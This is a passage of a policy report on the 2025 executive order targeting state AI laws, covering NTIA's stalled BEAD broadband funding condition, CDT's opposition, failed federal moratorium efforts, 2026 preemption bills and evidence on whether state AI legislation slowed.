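Discretionary grants would need separate analysis because each program has its own statute. An agency can give states fair warning by setting terms before they apply, and few single grants are large enough to coerce a state. But the agency would still need authority from Congress to impose a condition, and the condition would have to relate to the grant. A condition on state AI laws would relate more clearly to a grant for AI research than to the court modernization grant in the example above.

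States might also have trouble getting a judge to decide whether the BEAD condition is lawful. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. It also sent challenges to a single federal court in Washington, which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless the court finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that a condition the statute doesn't authorize is not a BEAD decision, or they could bring a constitutional claim, which courts are reluctant to block. But the Supreme Court took a narrow view of the first kind of argument in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). A condition with a weak legal basis could therefore stay in place for some time.

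### What NTIA has done

NTIA missed the order's March 11, 2026 deadline for a notice linking BEAD money to state AI laws. Days earlier, it had said it needed more time to review 188 written comments on how states should use the leftover funds. It also delayed general guidance on non-deployment spending, which was due that month.

Officials set new target dates and missed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April he expected a plan within two months, and Roth promised guidance "this summer". She said at the June hearing, when asked about the AI condition, that NTIA had made "no final decision" and that the result would comply with the law. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Matsui is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order.

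On September 3 NTIA announced that some of the $21 billion would pay for another round of construction, for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) notes that the agency gave no figure for the new round and left other uses to later guidance. The next day NTIA said this guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The new round may weaken the order's threat, because the ban on non-deployment funds does not cover money spent on construction.

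NTIA had still not issued the AI notice when Roll Call published *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) on September 29. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had written to the agency asking how states could use the money. It is unclear whether NTIA has issued the notice since.

Without a notice or a list of onerous laws, NTIA had no basis under the order to disqualify a particular state. No state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law or to have changed a law to keep it, and no court is known to have ruled on either funding condition. McGrail wrote in January that state attorneys general were preparing to challenge the order, but they have no BEAD decision to contest until NTIA acts.

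The delay has nonetheless held up as much as $21 billion for all states, including those with no AI laws that the administration would object to. The AI condition may have contributed, but Roth attributed the wait to caution about how states would spend the funds. The unfinished condition still gives state legislators a reason to hesitate over AI bills, since they cannot tell which ones would put their state's share at risk.

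## How does CDT's criticism fit into the fight over a ban on state AI laws?

Trump signed the order after two attempts in Congress to stop state AI laws failed in 2025. CDT campaigned against the first attempt, and its response to the order repeats much of what it argued then.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments, with limited exceptions, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the ban to BEAD money, which prompted Null's objection.

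CDT signed three coalition letters against the moratorium. The first, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), went to House leaders three days before the vote. The second came from The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, and went to senators on June 12. In the third, on June 25, Demand Progress and its co-signers told the Senate they would accept no version of the moratorium. CDT took the same position in its own newsletter a day later, writing that there was "no acceptable version".

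The signers argued that AI was already hurting people. They cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, biased decisions about health care, and fake sexual images of thousands of women and girls. Givens raised such harms again when she criticized the order six months later.

CDT was particularly concerned about discrimination. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads its disability rights work, and Travis Hall gave examples in a 2025 op-ed, *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities*. They explained that some landlords use software that scores prospective tenants and may count medical debt against them. Disabled people are twice as likely as others to have past-due medical debt, so the software can reject disabled applicants more often, even if no one asks about disability. Facial recognition can also fail on people with facial differences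 because developers trained it on too few of them, which can keep someone from taking an exam or boarding a plane.

CDT's other main objection was that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to replace the state laws it would suspend. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), an industry group, drew the opposite conclusion, telling senators that a moratorium would give Congress "the space" to write a national framework. But the moratorium did not require Congress to write one, and companies already free of state rules would have had less reason to want a federal law.

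The coalition overstated its case when it called the moratorium "total immunity". Federal civil rights law would still have applied, and Aboulafia and Hall acknowledged that the Americans with Disabilities Act offers some recourse. But a rejected job applicant can use that law only if she suspects that software screened her out. Some state laws require employers to tell applicants when they use AI, and the moratorium would probably have blocked those laws.

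The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. CDT can fairly say that Congress rejected this moratorium, but the margin probably exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption in general, since supporters had negotiated a compromise to save the moratorium before it failed.

### The defense bill and the leaked order

Aboulafia and Hall had predicted that supporters of a ban would try again in other must-pass legislation. In November 2025, supporters tried to add one to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. More than 250 organizations objected in a letter described in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Prominent Republican governors also opposed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, and the lawmakers drafting the bill did not support it. The text they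 released on December 7 contained no preemption provision.

A draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked in November. The next day, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that the draft already included plans for a Justice Department task force and a threat to broadband money. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, called the version Trump signed "legally more watertight".

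CDT treats Congress's failures to pass a moratorium as a reason to reject the order, and Tech Policy Press's commentary similarly describes the draft as an admission that the moratorium could not pass. This argument is stronger politically than legally. Courts generally infer little from failed bills, because members oppose a bill for many reasons. Congress's refusal to create a new ban also does not cancel powers that agencies already have, though it leaves officials to rely on older statutes.

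Two days before Trump signed the order, CDT also joined a letter from the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) against Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act. Under the bill, an AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to exempt it from a federal regulation for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The office could overrule an agency that refused. Cruz said the exemptions would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within limits that protect safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*.

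The letter called the bill "a moratorium by another name". The comparison is loose because the bill would waive federal regulations, not state laws. But CDT's opposition to the bill shows that, beyond defending states' rights, it objects to exempting AI companies from accountability at either level of government.

### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of preemption point first to the number of state proposals. TechNet, a network of technology executives, backed the order and complained that more than 1,000 state bills in 2025 had created a "maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) that fragmented laws could deprive small businesses of tools they need to grow. Legal costs are harder for a start-up to absorb because it has far fewer customers to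 spread them over than a large company selling in the same states.

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a December 2026 event, he gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He said some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

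*Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, published by Adam Thierer's think tank, the R Street Institute, uses the term "Sacramento effect" for the pressure on companies to follow California's rules everywhere, which would leave people in Ohio living under rules written by legislators they could not vote for. R Street also argued that a national, light-touch policy helped America lead in internet technology in the 1990s, and that a patchwork of state laws would now weaken it against China.

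R Street agrees with CDT on some points. It warned agencies not to use the order to claim powers that Congress had not clearly given them, and it expected states to keep enforcing general laws on consumer protection and civil rights.

The bill counts are weak evidence of a burden, because bills that fail impose no requirements. CCIA's own tally for 2025 was 1,134 AI bills introduced and 131 enacted, about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

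CDT and its allies replied that regulation can help innovation. They compared AI to the automobile and argued that people adopt a new technology more readily when companies are held accountable for the harm it causes. That is plausible, but in their three letters they gave no measurements to support it and did not weigh the cost of differing laws to small firms.

The small-firm argument is strongest for ordinary products, such as hiring software, that many companies sell across state lines. It applies much less to California's and New York's safety laws for the most advanced AI systems, called frontier models, because few small firms build these models. The China argument is harder to assess, since its supporters rarely identify a state law that has slowed an American developer.

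### Would CDT accept any preemption?

In its statements, CDT rejects a moratorium of any length but does not rule out a national AI law. In an email, *CDT produces groundbreaking research on state level AI initiatives*, it said AI's opportunities and risks demanded "a smart, effective strategy on the national level". In the coalition letters it signed, CDT asked Congress for "meaningful federal protections" and for states to keep the ability to lead. The Leadership Conference letter objected specifically to Congress preempting state laws "now", before adopting comprehensive safeguards.

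These positions are consistent with a federal floor, which sets minimum protections that states may exceed. A federal ceiling would prevent states from going further. Hall told The New York Times that Congress should continue to reject preemption. This suggests that CDT would oppose a ceiling, but he was speaking about an order that offered no protections in exchange. CDT has not said how strong a federal law would need to be before it would accept limits on the states.

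Some supporters of preemption have moved partly toward CDT's position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus after the moratorium debate that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework, though this consensus leaves open what the framework must contain.

### Congress in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House issued the recommendations requested in the order. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The same day, House opponents introduced H.R. 8031, the GUARDRAILS Act, to repeal the administration's preemption efforts. ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, saw no clear consensus in Congress on the scope of federal AI regulation. CDT appears to have made no public statement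 on either proposal.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed compromise, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would have displaced. The sponsors also planned to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

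In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. The draft thus offered some protections that the moratorium and the order lacked, but it would have done little about other harms that concern CDT, such as a landlord's software rejecting a disabled tenant.

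Critics doubted that courts could separate development from use. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter, gave the example of a state law against chatbots that help users build biological weapons. A company would comply largely by training its model to refuse, so it could argue that the law regulates development. The letter added that the threat of long litigation might deter a state attorney general even if the state would eventually win. CDT did not sign the letter, but the argument resembles its complaint about the order.

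Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which excludes most AI companies. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by November 29. The change brings the bill closer to what CDT's coalition requested in 2025, but it gives up much of the uniformity that industry wants. Schruers said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, still objected to the bill's three-year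 limit on states because three years is "a lifetime in AI".

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a moratorium nor a national framework. A new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House convenes in January, and bills not passed by then will lapse. CDT appears to have taken no public position on the June draft or the FRONTIER Act, so readers have to infer its view of floor preemption from what it signed in 2025.

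### Did the order chill state legislation?

CDT called the order a "set of largely toothless directives", as Reason (2025) reported, but also said Trump designed it to chill state action. Both claims can be true, because a legislator may avoid a lawsuit or funding dispute even if the state would probably win. Adam Billen of Encode, an AI safety group, went further, predicting a "huge" chilling effect even if courts overturned everything in the order, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

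State legislatures kept passing AI laws after the order. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Ten of the remaining 21 states were still in session.

Part of that drop is due to legislative calendars rather than federal action. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had little opportunity to pass AI laws in 2026.

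If the threat to broadband money had deterred legislators, states with more BEAD funding might have passed fewer AI laws. On July 1, states without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, compared with $742 million for the others, but that difference depended on California. Babwah Brennen calculated that once California passed a law, the averages would be $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for those with one. California has since enacted several, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The comparison is crude because it uses each state's total award, while the order threatens only the non-deployment part. Republican and Democratic states passed AI laws at similar rates, 61 and 69 percent.

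The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, whereas only California and New York had enacted such laws in 2025. Many of the new laws protect children, a subject the administration had promised to leave alone. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and Colorado replaced the best-known one. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced this shift, but notes that child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. Reports of chatbots harming teenagers gave legislators a separate reason to act, and industry had opposed Colorado's law well before the order.

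Frontier safety laws are a harder test of the order's influence because they regulate the companies the administration most wants to protect. New York, which enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025, has opened registration for large developers ahead of the law's January 1, 2027 start date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further than New York or California in July 2026, when it signed the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor also signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto.

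Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier safety law in the first half of 2026, although several others had considered one. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier companies but did not require risk assessments or audits. States may have done less because they feared the federal government, because industry lobbied them, or because they believed laws in a few large states already cover the main developers.

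The totals cannot separate these causes because the order applied to every state at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Congress was also considering preemption throughout the year, so a cautious legislator might have waited for a federal law even if Trump had never signed the order. The counts leave out bills that nobody introduced and provisions that sponsors removed in private. They also don't show whether the order provoked some states into passing laws sooner than they otherwise would have.

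Fiefia's experience in Utah is more direct evidence of federal pressure. His bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called it unfixable, and he withdrew it in 2026, but he plans to bring it back in the coming session. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* identifies direct pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida as a tactic separate from the order.
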